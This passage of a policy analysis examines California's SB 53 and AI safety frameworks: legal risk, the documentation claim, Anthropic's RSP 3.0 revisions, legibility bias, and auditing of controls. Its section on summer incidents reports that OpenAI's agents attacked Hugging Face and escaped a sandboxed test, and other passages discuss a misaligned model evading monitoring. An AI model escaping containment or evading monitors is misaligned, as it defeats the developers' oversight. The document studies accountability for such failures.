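| Option | Yearly benefit | Cost of reliable testing | Expected legal cost | Net value |
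|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise six weeks, make no extra effort | $500,000 | $0 | $2,000,000 | −$1,500,000 |
| Promise six weeks, book testers early so that the chance of a breach falls to 2% | $500,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Write that the company "may" use outside testers | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The company does best by booking the testers early, so the law has made the testing more reliable, as supporters of SB 53 hope. But if reliable testing cost $1 million instead of $200,000, booking early would lose the company $700,000, and it would write "may". Legal risk therefore works best for methods that are cheap to carry out dependably, and worst for methods that are new and expensive or have unpredictable results. Many tests for catastrophic risk are of the second kind.

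A higher penalty would not solve the problem by itself. It would make companies keep their promises, but it would also make promises riskier to publish. A rule setting the minimum content of a promise would stop companies from avoiding that risk by promising very little, but SB 53 has no such rule.

Developers have softened their wording, as this calculation predicts. Zhu counted far more weakened commitments than strengthened ones in framework revisions, and in June 2026 xAI removed the numerical limit on lying from its framework but kept running the test. A company might do this because it valued the test but feared being held to a published limit, or because it had lost confidence in the limit.

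The clearest retreat was Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause development. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, the company replaced the pledge with published roadmaps of goals that it grades itself against, according to the Tech Trenches blog post *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. Anthropic would have had trouble defending itself if the Attorney General had claimed that the old pledge required a pause, while a missed goal is much harder to prosecute.

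Anthropic cited competition as its reason. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that one-sided commitments no longer made sense given what rivals were doing. The timing also fits a fear of liability, but companies were weakening their promises before SB 53 became law. OpenAI heavily revised its commitments in April 2025, five months before the governor signed the bill. Competition could explain the changes both before and after the law, while liability under SB 53 could explain only the later ones. A memo in which a developer's lawyers advised removing a threshold because of SB 53 would be much better evidence of a liability motive, and discovery is one of the few ways such a memo might become public.

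### Free-speech challenges

A developer could also challenge the duty to publish under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. Since the Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Zauderer*, states have usually been able to require businesses to publish factual, uncontroversial information about what they sell, if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. Courts are much more skeptical of laws that require a company to give its opinion on a disputed subject.

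Litigation over California's climate laws suggests which AI disclosures courts might let states require. A federal appeals court let California collect emissions figures but kept its block on the climate-risk reports. AI frameworks are more like the climate-risk reports, and experts disagree about catastrophic AI risk at least as much as they do about the financial risks of climate change. Incident reports and release dates are more like the emissions figures.

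California could answer that SB 53 only requires developers to state facts about their own procedures. The same appeals court rejected a similar argument in 2024, when the social network X challenged a law that made platforms report how they defined and moderated content such as hate speech and disinformation. The court found that the reporting rules probably violated the First Amendment. SB 53 is easier to defend in one respect, because a protocol for securing model weights is far less political than a definition of hate speech.

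xAI has challenged a different California law, AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish summaries of the data they trained their models on. The company argues that the law compels speech and exposes trade secrets. The trade-secret argument would carry less weight against SB 53, which lets developers redact such material.

No developer appears to have challenged SB 53 or the RAISE Act on free-speech grounds. If one did and won, it could withdraw its framework, and the Attorney General could no longer enforce the promises in it. The Unfair Competition Law would still cover any misleading safety claims the company continued to make, so its lawyers would have a reason to advise it to say very little.

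## The claim that the laws only document existing practice

Critics suspect that the duty to publish did not change how developers test their models when it took effect, and developers might go on testing exactly as before if a court struck it down. The critics' *documentation claim* is that disclosure laws only record what developers already did and would have done anyway. Dated documents can largely settle what developers already did. Most of the disagreement is about what they would have done without the laws.

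### The argument and its missing premise

The case for the documentation claim rests on four premises:

1. *The covered developers had already published frameworks.* Anthropic published its first in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024, according to Zhu. After that month's AI summit in Seoul, nine more companies followed. Seven of them (Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI) published a framework or a draft in February 2025, seven months before Governor Newsom signed SB 53.
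2. *Everyone involved knew this.* The Legislature put it in SB 53's findings, and Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, credited it in December 2025 with "formalizing achievable transparency practices that responsible labs already voluntarily follow".
3. *The law leaves the content to the developer.* SB 53 encourages transparency reports that match or exceed industry best practice, but it doesn't require them.
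4. *The compliance documents restate earlier policy.* Anthropic described much of its own as "an evolution of practices we've followed for years". OpenAI (2026) announced its document by explaining that its existing Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" and that the new text applies relevant parts of it.

All four premises are broadly true and support the first half of the claim well. They don't establish the second half, because a company that did something voluntarily in 2025 might have stopped in 2026. The argument also requires that developers would have kept up their practices without a law, and their habit of weakening commitments when they revise their frameworks is evidence against that. Critics can answer that developers kept weakening commitments after the law took effect, so the law could have had no effect even if developers would have cut back without it.

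In its findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), the California Legislature states an intent to create more transparency but does not promise much more. It adds that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

### How companies had kept voluntary promises

The best baseline for existing practice comes from the eight voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from fifteen AI companies in 2023. They covered matters such as adversarial testing, security and public reporting, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each copied word for word from their text. A company received a point for each indicator that its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed it had met.

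The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum at the time (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) took the top six places, each with at least 60%. The claim that the laws only document existing practice therefore fits those six much better than it fits the industry as a whole, and SB 53 targets companies like them.

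Protecting model weights was the worst result, with an average of 17%. That commitment had three indicators, so if each counted equally, the sixteen companies earned about 8 of 48 possible points:

16 × 3 × 0.17 ≈ 8

Eleven companies, including Meta, scored zero on securing model weights. Some of them barely develop models of their own, so the commitment hardly applied to them. A zero could also mean that a company protected its weights well without disclosing it, since only one of the eight commitments concerned public reporting. Either way, SB 53 could add more information about weight security than about almost anything else, because it requires every large developer to describe how it secures unreleased weights.

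Wang and colleagues suggested that companies publish a report six months after making a promise, explaining whether they had changed anything because of it. SB 53 doesn't require this. If each framework had to mark the practices that began after 1 January 2026, the first half of the documentation claim would be far easier to check.

### What six developers changed

The table lists what six developers with published frameworks did around the date SB 53 took effect. The details for Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI come mostly from Zhu's coding of their frameworks.

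| Developer | Document | Added | Dropped or loosened | Highest level the documents show | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Separate compliance framework, 19 December 2025; new versions on 2 March, 8 June and 24 July 2026 | Risk tiers for harmful manipulation (March) | Thresholds revised in three of the four versions | Policy | EU code; changes to its voluntary policy |
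| OpenAI | Separate compliance framework, 28 May 2026 | Sections on manipulation and loss of control, largely "exploratory" | Nothing from the Preparedness Framework | Text | EU code |
| Google DeepMind | Version 3.1 of its existing framework, 17 April 2026 | 11 new commitments, 10 strengthened | 6 commitments | Policy | EU code; more capable models |
| Meta | Existing framework rewritten and renamed, 7 April 2026 | 57 new commitments, 13 strengthened | "Do not release" became "Deploy with mitigations" for high-risk models | Policy | New AI leadership; European deadlines |
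| Microsoft | Existing framework revised, February 2026 | 8 new commitments, 4 strengthened | 9 commitments, including how often it discusses improvements | Policy | EU code |
| xAI | Framework for SB 53, 30 December 2025; replaced 30 June 2026 | SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk and more detail on security; later, filters and hacking tests | Numerical limit on lying (June) | Text in December; policy in June | EU code; more capable models |

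These documents can't show practice, but changed thresholds and release rules are at least evidence of policy, assuming the companies mean what they publish.

The wording of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* can reveal which law prompted a passage. The framework's definition of loss of control includes conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, the same list as in SB 53. Its threshold for severe harm also resembles SB 53's, though OpenAI wrote "fatalities" where the statute also counts serious injuries. SB 53 doesn't mention manipulation, so the sections on that subject in OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents almost certainly come from the EU code. OpenAI admits that its approach to manipulation is in its early stages, and it thinks monitoring after release will work better than testing beforehand. SB 53 requires every large developer to address the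 use of outside experts, but OpenAI wrote only that it "may" seek their input.

xAI's December framework, which the company wrote for SB 53, is the cleanest test in the table. Zhu found 9 material changes in it, against 34 in the revision of August 2025 and 44 in the revision of June 2026. Complying with the law took fewer changes than either of the revisions around it, which is what the documentation claim predicts.

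### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from 2023, committed the company to apply a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), if a model reached a certain capability, such as being able to help make a biological weapon. Anthropic also committed to pause scaling, delay deployment or both whenever its ability to build larger models exceeded its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. The company began to soften this commitment before any of these laws existed. In October 2024 it wrote that, if it could not apply the next level's safeguards immediately, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels".

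Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026, less than eight weeks after SB 53. Anthropic now says it will delay development or deployment if it has or will soon have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would lift the delay once it had a strong argument that the risk was contained, or once it no longer believed it had a significant lead. The new condition doesn't cover a close race, when a company may most need to slow down.

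Anthropic dropped several more specific commitments at the same time. It used to reassess a model fully after a fourfold increase in *effective compute*, which combines computing power with the efficiency of the training method, or after six months of further tuning. It replaced those triggers with a published Risk Report every three to six months. It also dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, and did not mention this in its long explanation.

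Anthropic's post *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives three reasons for the change it announces. First, capability thresholds turned out to be hard to judge. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't argue that the risk is low, but passing them isn't enough to show that the risk is high. Second, governments moved slowly. Third, one company may be unable to build the safeguards for the most capable models, since a RAND report describes the top level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

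A fourth reason is more awkward for supporters of hard thresholds. Anthropic argued that its old policy discouraged it from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because the admission would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI.

Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of the change to Anthropic's policy and became more positive. They point out that Anthropic kept every safeguard it already had. Earlier versions also had an escape clause, in a footnote, that let the company lower its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company would not keep. But they think the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable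 risks, and that other companies will use it as an excuse to promise less. They argue that a Risk Report that admits high risk and justifies release anyway would not cause the alarm that a pause would.

SB 53 did not prevent Anthropic from rewriting its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and it probably did not cover that document. In December, Anthropic had named its separate Frontier Compliance Framework as its framework under SB 53 and described the RSP as a voluntary policy. If that division holds, the duty to publish a justification within 30 days applied to the compliance framework and not to the RSP's pause pledge. A court might disagree, since the RSP also fits the statute's definition of documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic published a justification anyway, as it had for earlier revisions. Fear of SB 53's penalties is also a less convincing motive for the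 change if the statute did not cover the pledge.

In the same December post, Anthropic claimed that the law would keep companies from "quietly" abandoning their commitments as competition intensified. Two months later, it publicly abandoned its best-known commitment, citing competition. The company could fairly reply that the December claim was about transparency practices, which version 3.0 expanded. Still, a law that only prevents companies from abandoning commitments without telling the public offers much less than the word "commitment" suggests.

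Anthropic publishes its new self-graded goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and says this approach borrows from the transparency laws it has championed. If so, the kind of law that supporters hoped would make companies' promises firmer also helped Anthropic justify replacing firm promises with goals. The influence ran both ways, since Anthropic had argued for such a law before California passed one.

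In one case, the law may have preserved a practice that Anthropic would otherwise have dropped. Version 3.0 of the RSP removed radiological and nuclear risks, along with references to cyber operations. Anthropic's compliance framework covered all three in December, and the changelog that Zhu reproduces records no removal since. SB 53 names radiological and nuclear weapons and cyberattacks in its definition of catastrophic risk, so Anthropic would struggle to leave them out of the framework. This difference between the voluntary policy and the legal one is about the closest the public documents come to showing what Anthropic would have done without the law, though the EU code may have had the same effect. It is unclear how much the difference matters, because Williams and Freund suspect that Anthropic removed the subjects after deciding they were unlikely to lead to catastrophe, and a company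 can describe a risk in a legal document while spending very little on it.

Anthropic's commitments on security audits show that the law can make a commitment enforceable but can't make it specific. The old RSP called for plans to audit the security program, which the company expected to include independent checks of its threat modeling, sample-based audits of its controls and tests by well-known experts. Version 3.0 dropped that passage. The nearest equivalent is in the compliance framework, where Anthropic says that it regularly tests its security controls and has them independently reviewed. The Attorney General can enforce that statement, but it is so general that it would be hard to violate.

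### Changes after the summer incidents

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI made or promised changes that SB 53 did not require, such as a system for identifying disobedient agents and better isolated test environments. Unlike anything in the table, these are actual or promised changes to practice, and they concern a specific failure.

OpenAI appears to have changed how it runs tests in the summer, but its published frameworks did not change to match. Zhu's September collection contains no version of either framework later than 28 May. Someone who relied on frameworks alone would have recorded a change in May, when OpenAI mostly restated its policy, and missed the one in the summer.

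Anthropic disclosed similar break-ins in July and issued a new version of its compliance framework that month, but according to the changelog, it did so to bring a threshold for automated AI research into line with an RSP revision of 8 July, which came before the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic also updated its roadmap on 29 July. That date would fit a response to the incidents, but the date alone is weak evidence.

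Events are the more likely cause of OpenAI's changes because they explain both the timing and the content. The prospect of a lawsuit may also have contributed, but that lawsuit would have relied on laws older than SB 53.

The attack also casts doubt on an assumption shared by critics and supporters, that the documents describe what companies do. OpenAI's May framework listed among its security measures that "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default" ("egress" means outgoing connections). About six weeks later, its agents escaped from a test. OpenAI could argue that the sentence concerns the protection of model weights, or that "by default" allows exceptions. Even so, it would have given a reader in June too much confidence in OpenAI's containment. The claim that the laws only document existing practice may therefore give them too much credit, since a compliance document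 can record a practice that doesn't work as described.

### What supporters can say in reply

Supporters' simplest reply is that the laws made slower developers catch up. The evidence for this is mixed, and no new developers seem to have started publishing frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* assessed twelve developers with published frameworks in December 2025, and Zhu also counted twelve in September 2026. The best evidence for this reply would be a developer that had refused to publish anything until SB 53 forced it to, but neither study includes one.

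Existing frameworks did grow. Zhu coded twelve revisions, six from before 1 January 2026 and six from after, and found 52 new commitments in the earlier group and 121 in the later one, or about 9 and 20 per revision. But Meta's rewrite accounts for 57 of the 121, and without it the later average falls to about 13. Meta is the most plausible case of catching up. It had published no evidence of protecting its model weights by the end of 2024, and in April 2026 it more than doubled the number of commitments in its framework. The same revision also allowed Meta to release a model that had crossed its high-risk threshold if strong evidence showed that its safeguards reduced the risk enough. These are changes to text and policy, and California's law is only one of their possible causes.

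A more ambitious reply is that publication deters developers from weakening their commitments. So far the record mostly contradicts it. Of the existing commitments that developers materially changed, they weakened, removed or relocated 78% in the revisions before 1 January 2026 and 72% in those after. With six revisions in each period, that difference is too small to be meaningful. According to Williams and Freund, version 3.0 led some people to stop trusting Anthropic's promises. But that loss of trust came from Anthropic having published a policy in 2023 that no law required. The best evidence for the reply is the narrower finding that Anthropic kept nuclear, radiological and cyber risks in the document the law requires.

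The remaining reply is that a legal duty strengthens safety staff inside the company by giving them an argument that a product manager can't easily dismiss. There is real evidence for this mechanism, though it predates the laws. Anthropic says that its voluntary RSP pushed it to develop better classifiers for blocking dangerous requests and answers, because it could not release certain models without them. It switched on the full set of ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, and it says that some other companies have since adopted similar filters. Anthropic is praising its own policy, but it specifies the method and the date, and it admits in the same post that other parts of the plan failed. Published commitments can therefore change practice, at least when they are specific and a launch depends on them.

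It is much less clear that a commitment carries more weight inside a company when the law requires it. Anthropic's classifiers came from a voluntary rule that was stricter than anything in SB 53. Before the law, it was hard to tell who at most other developers would have used a legal requirement to enforce commitments internally. In SaferAI's assessment, the median score for naming an executive responsible for risk was zero, and only Anthropic described the role in detail.

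Under OpenAI's compliance framework, the company's heads of safety and preparedness can propose changes to the document, as can its general counsel and compliance chief. Material updates go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI has also promised to keep the document "state-of-the-art", and an engineer who wants a better test can cite that promise. But the legal department runs the process and, in collaboration with other staff, determines which updates the promise requires.

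## Which safety methods disclosure favours

*Legibility bias* is the tendency of disclosure to reward methods that are easy to describe and score over methods that work but are hard to show. For example, an engineer who asks for a better hacking test can cite the framework's section on testing, and the score will appear in the next transparency report. A request for two more researchers to study what happens inside a model is much harder to support this way, even if their work would reduce risk more. If the bias is strong, a disclosure law could change developers' methods without making anyone safer.

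### Three reasons for a lopsided framework

Suppose a framework spends four pages on tests for biological weapons and one sentence on how the company monitors its own AI agents. A reader can't tell which of these explanations is correct:

| Explanation | What the staff do | How the framework misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming | Run the biological tests in a way that gives good scores without lowering the risk | It overstates the testing |
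| Withholding for security | Test well and monitor well, but keep the monitoring details from attackers | It understates the monitoring |
| Legibility bias | Test well and monitor little, because the tests win the budget | It doesn't |

Nursing homes offer an example of gaming. The working paper *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* found that homes improved in several core areas for an inspection, but nearly all of the improvement disappeared as soon as the inspection ended.

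SB 53's ban on misleading statements can cover some gaming, such as a false claim about how staff ran a test, but it can't cover legibility bias, because a framework can have that bias even if every sentence in it is true.

### The two-task model

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explained how a reward for one task can harm another. They used the example of paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Critics expected them to neglect what the tests miss, such as curiosity, creative thinking, and spoken and written communication. The critics' argument has four steps:

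1. A worker divides limited attention between two tasks that both matter.
2. The employer can measure only one of them.
3. When the employer pays for the measured task, an hour on it earns the worker more than before, while an hour on the other task earns the same.
4. The worker moves hours to the measured task until the last hour on each brings the same return.

In the AI case, the developer is the worker, and the customers, raters and officials who read its reports are the employer. Suppose a developer has 100 staff-weeks to divide between hacking tests, which it publishes, and monitoring of its own agents, which it doesn't. The first weeks of any method find the most problems, so let the protection from each equal the square root of the weeks spent on it:

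total protection = √(weeks of testing) + √(weeks of monitoring)

A developer that cares only about protection splits the time equally and gets 7.1 + 7.1 = 14.1, after rounding. If good publicity makes protection from testing worth twice as much to the company as protection from monitoring, its best choice is to spend four times as long on testing as on monitoring. Published testing then rises by 60%, but total protection falls to 8.9 + 4.5 = 13.4.

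Publicity might also persuade the company to spend more on safety overall. The table shows how much more it would need to spend. It also covers a harsher case in which the failure of either method can cause a disaster, so protection is only as good as the weaker method.

| Situation | Weeks of testing | Weeks of monitoring | Protection if the methods add up | Protection if the weaker method decides |
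|---|---|---|---|---|
| No publicity | 50 | 50 | 14.1 | 7.1 |
| Publicity, same staff | 80 | 20 | 13.4 | 4.5 |
| Publicity, 11% more staff time | 89 | 22 | 14.1 | 4.7 |
| Publicity, 150% more staff time | 200 | 50 | 21.2 | 7.1 |

If the methods' contributions to safety add together, a small budget increase offsets the loss. But if safety depends only on the weaker method, the company needs two and a half times the staff to return to its original level of safety. The harm from legibility bias therefore depends heavily on whether a published method can make up for a neglected one. Hacking tests before release, for example, are a poor substitute for monitoring an agent that has already escaped.

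Holmstrom and Milgrom concluded that rewarding one task becomes less desirable as other tasks competing for the worker's attention get harder to measure. Sometimes the best contract is a fixed wage that doesn't depend on performance. They also found that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A developer could copy this by giving its monitoring team a budget that the testing team can't use, although the executives who set both budgets would still know which work the public sees.

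The model assumes the tasks compete for the same people. That fits safety research, which few people can do, but it fits less well over several years as companies train and hire more researchers.

Hong, Hossain and colleagues, in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, checked the prediction with 126 workers in Chinese factories. When the workers received a bonus for each piece they made, they produced more, but quality, which earned no bonus, fell.

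### Report cards for heart surgeons

In December 1990 New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery, and Pennsylvania followed in November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons can notice frailty that isn't recorded in the data. They could therefore improve their published rates by turning away patients who were sicker than the data showed.

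Death rates among surgical patients can't show this, because they leave out the patients whom surgeons turn away. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) avoids the problem by following elderly heart-attack patients, whether or not they had surgery. Hospitals have little choice about which of these patients they admit, because a heart attack is an emergency. The study used difference-in-differences to compare trends in the two states with trends elsewhere from 1987 to 1994. It measured how ill patients were by hospital spending on each patient, or the patient's time in hospital, in the year before the heart attack.

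After New York and Pennsylvania introduced report cards, their bypass patients became about 4% to 5% less ill relative to those in other states. Heart-attack patients did not become less ill, so the surgeons had shifted toward healthier people. Among sicker heart-attack patients, the share who returned to hospital with heart failure rose by just over 2 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%, and the rate of repeat heart attacks rose by about half a point, from a base of 5.5%. Whether deaths among these patients rose depends on the assumed date when the report cards took effect.

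Meanwhile, the death rate of bypass patients fell by about one percentage point, so anyone who read only the report cards would have concluded that heart care was improving.

The study covers at most the first four years, and hospitals may have improved later. The report cards also did some good, since more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals. When Dranove and colleagues compared the two states only with their neighbors, the harm to sicker patients was statistically significant, but the rise in spending no longer was.

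The surgeons' behaviour was closer to gaming than to legibility bias. An AI developer could do the equivalent by choosing which tests to run. SB 53 requires large developers to summarize the risk assessments they carried out, so a company that skips a test it expects to fail has no bad result to summarize. Charnock and colleagues raise a related concern that pressure to publish could discourage companies from looking too closely at their own internal governance practices.

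Nursing homes offer a closer example of legibility bias. In *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality* (2012), the economist Susan Feng Lu studied a federal rule that made homes publish some measures of quality but not others. Scores improved on the published measures and got worse on the rest. Lu found no evidence that homes had cut spending on staff or other inputs to quality, which suggests that they had redirected existing effort. Lu (2023) later told a US Senate committee that the surgeons' "cherry picking" and the neglect of unpublished measures, or "teaching to the test", are separate problems.

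*Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research and finds modest improvements in some outcomes, but also signs that surgeons avoided high-risk cases and became less willing to adopt innovative techniques. The finding about new techniques is the most relevant to whether disclosure spreads new safety methods. The review is narrative and doesn't formally assess the quality of each study. Still, a similar effect is plausible in AI, because a team's first results with an unfamiliar safety method will often look worse than its results with a familiar one.

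### Sorting the methods

A safety method can fit a disclosure law badly because it is hard to show that the method works, or because explaining how it works would help someone defeat it. The table sorts eight methods by how well they fit the topics that SB 53 requires a framework to describe. *Red-teaming* means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, *alignment training* means training a model to behave as its developer intends, and *interpretability* is the study of how a model works internally.

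| Method | Closest SB 53 topic | What a developer can publish | Main obstacle | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for biological and hacking capabilities | Thresholds | Scores set against a limit | Some test questions are themselves hazardous | Good |
| Tests of safeguards against misuse | Mitigations | Share of attacks blocked | Successful attacks must stay secret | Good |
| Outside red-teaming | Third-party assessment | Who tested, for how long, and what they found | The company chooses the scope | Good |
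| Protection of model weights | Security of unreleased weights | Encryption standards, audits | Details help thieves | Mixed |
| Monitoring of internal use | Risk from internal use | Share of activity covered | Details help an attacker or a misaligned model evade it | Poor |
| Alignment training | Mitigations, at a stretch | A description of the training | No agreed proof that it worked | Poor |
| Interpretability | Mitigations, at a stretch | Research findings | Findings rarely give a pass or a fail | Poor |
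| Security culture | Internal governance | Policies, training, drills | Habits are hard to measure | Poor |

Charnock and colleagues argue that describing alignment training will generally not expose a particular weakness, whereas describing a specific monitor or filter could. So a developer that says little about its alignment training can't easily cite security as the reason.

SB 53 partly addresses the difficulty with internal monitoring, because it lists internal use among the ten topics a framework must cover and lets large developers send their risk summaries to the state in confidence. It has no comparable provision for alignment training or interpretability, and a framework can cover all ten topics without mentioning either.

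Red-teaming fits disclosure well only when the testers know what they are looking for. Open-ended red-teaming, which searches for kinds of danger nobody has listed, produces no score to compare with a threshold. Most frameworks don't mention it. Anthropic described such work in 2022, but its framework doesn't show whether the practice continued.

### What developers report

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the frameworks on several of the methods in the table:

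| Kind of method | Highest score | The other frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Testing what models can do | Anthropic, 64% | Down to 0%, for Cohere |
| Securing model weights | Amazon, 74% | Down to 0%, for Naver and xAI |
| Safeguards against misuse | Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, 40% each | Between 10% and 30% |
| Assurance against loss of control | OpenAI, 30% | Nine of the twelve at 10% or below |
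| Risk culture | Nvidia, 75% | Eight of the twelve at 10% or below |

Loss of control and risk culture scored poorly, as the sorting predicts. The highest security scores were better than expected. Amazon's description filled nearly three pages and named its encryption standards, so a company can publish a good deal about security if it wants to. xAI scored zero on security, but it later described its security more fully in the framework it wrote for SB 53.

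Safeguards against misuse scored lower than expected, given how well they suit disclosure. A developer can count how often attackers get past its filters, yet no framework set a numerical limit on successful attacks. Developers may not commit to a result even when it is easy to measure, especially when a precise promise carries legal risk.

These scores come from frameworks written before SB 53 took effect, so the law can't have caused the pattern. A simpler explanation is that nobody yet has a mature method for controlling a misaligned model. Google DeepMind called its thresholds for misalignment "exploratory and intended for illustration only". Methods that are hard to demonstrate are often also immature, so it isn't possible to tell from a low score which of the two explains it.

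The evidence from 2026 documents is mixed. xAI's and OpenAI's latest frameworks still contain little on loss of control. But Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI has described how it monitors its in-house coding agents for misalignment, and that Anthropic gave its staff 24 hours to stress-test Claude Mythos Preview's alignment before wide internal use. These are individual examples, and no study seems to have counted how often each kind of method appears in 2026 system cards.

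### In defense of legible methods

A method that a company can't explain to outsiders may not work. Any developer can claim to have a strong security culture, and a law that gave credit for such claims would be easy to exploit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* accepts that detailed commitments may expose a company to liability, but treats that exposure as the accountability that frameworks exist to provide. On this view, readers are right to prefer methods with published results.

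Nursing homes improved only temporarily for inspections, but their ratings still predicted which homes were better. Developers' published test scores might likewise show which companies are more careful, even if every company prepared for the tests.

A duty to disclose could also push researchers to make hard-to-demonstrate safety methods easier to report. MASK did this for honesty by measuring how often models lie. Charnock and colleagues report that METR has begun work on prototype tests of whether an agent can evade a monitoring system. They also want developers to publish scores for how much a model's written reasoning reveals about what it is doing. Such a score would let readers compare monitoring systems without learning how to evade them.

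None of this shows that disclosure laws produce such measures. Researchers published MASK months before California passed SB 53.

The defense is strongest for alignment training, where companies can describe what they do at little risk and readers can reasonably ask for evidence that it works. It is weaker for internal monitoring, because some of the information that would convince a skeptic would also help a misaligned model. It is weakest for new methods. An early interpretability tool might be worth using in release decisions years before anyone can score it, so a company that waits for a score will adopt it late.

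### Finding out whether effort has moved

To find out whether legibility bias has affected practice, researchers would need to know how developers divide staff time and computing power among safety methods. Project records and computing logs from early 2025 onward would be the best source.

A method's share of safety work can fall even as the work on it grows. Suppose a developer spent 100 staff-weeks on safety in 2025, including 40 on methods poorly suited to disclosure, and 200 in 2027, including 50 on those methods. Their share fell from 40% to 25%, but the company spent 10 more staff-weeks on them. Legibility bias would have done harm only if, without the law, the company would have spent more than 50 staff-weeks on these methods in 2027.

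Developers may also have moved staff to biological and hacking tests because their models became more dangerous in those areas. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing methods aimed at the same danger. For loss of control, these could be tests of deception, which developers publish as scores, and monitoring of in-house agents. If models became harder to control, developers should spend more time on both. The case for legibility bias would be strong if time spent on the tests grew after the governor signed SB 53 while time spent on monitoring stalled, and if managers cited the transparency report as the reason in the records.

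Records of effort would still not show whether neglected methods got worse. Lu could detect the decline in nursing homes only because data existed on qualities that homes did not have to publish. The nearest equivalent for AI is an assessment that METR released in 2026, after Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. Repeating the assessment every year with the same questions could show whether the companies' internal controls weakened as their published test results multiplied. However, the first assessment came after SB 53 took effect, so it can't serve as a pre-law baseline, and the companies can decline to join the next one.

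## Describing safety controls and certifying them

A safety *control* is a procedure a company uses to prevent or catch a failure, such as a rule that a second engineer must approve every change to the monitoring software. How much the public can trust a control depends on who has checked it and who would be held responsible for a false claim about it. Neither California nor New York requires developers to let outsiders check their controls, so developers can decline METR's next assessment.

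### Four degrees of assurance

Suppose a developer has the following rule. If a model crosses the company's hacking threshold, staff may not release it until testers have attacked its safeguards for two weeks and the safeguards have blocked at least 95% of the attacks. The company could give the public four degrees of assurance about this rule:

- *Description*: the company publishes the rule in its framework.
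- *Certification*: a named officer, such as the chief executive, signs a statement that to her knowledge staff followed the rule.
- *Management testing*: employees from outside the release team check the records of past releases, and the company reports any weakness they find.
- *Independent audit*: an outside auditor tests the records itself and signs its own opinion, which is called *attestation*.

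Suppose the testers finished their two weeks of testing in March, engineers then retrained the model, and the company released the new version without testing its safeguards again.

| Degree | What happens to the March mistake |
|---|---|
| Description | Nothing. The framework still contains the rule |
| Certification | The officer may discover the mistake by asking questions, or may sign in good faith because the release team told her that testing was complete |
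| Management testing | Staff compare the date of the test with the date of the final version and find the gap, but managers decide whether it is serious enough to report |
| Independent audit | The auditor finds the same gap, and managers can't keep it out of the auditor's report |

Even an audit may not show that a safety rule is any good, because staff can follow a rule whose threshold no model will ever reach. The auditor would have to judge the rule's design as well as whether staff follow it, and that requires a standard for what makes a rule good.

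AI developers also release few models, which makes their release rules hard to audit. Suppose staff break the rule in 10% of releases on average. A financial auditor who checked 25 transactions under an equally unreliable control would have a 93% chance of seeing at least one failure:

1 − 0.9^25 ≈ 0.93

With five releases in a year, even an auditor who checks them all has only a 41% chance of finding a failure, so an unreliable rule would get a clean report in most years. Auditing works much better for controls that operate thousands of times, such as the review of monitoring alerts.

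### The Sarbanes-Oxley precedent

American law has applied all of these degrees to companies' financial reports for two decades. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. Three of its provisions match the degrees that go beyond description.

Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to sign and certify each quarterly and annual report. They must state that they have reviewed it, that to their knowledge it contains no materially false statement, and that they have evaluated the company's controls. They must also tell the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in those controls and any fraud involving managers. Another section makes it a crime to certify a report knowing it is false, with up to 20 years in prison for the worst cases.

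Section 404(a) requires managers to test the company's controls over financial reporting each year and publish their conclusion on whether the controls work. They can't call the controls effective if they find a *material weakness*, a flaw that leaves a reasonable possibility of a material error getting through.

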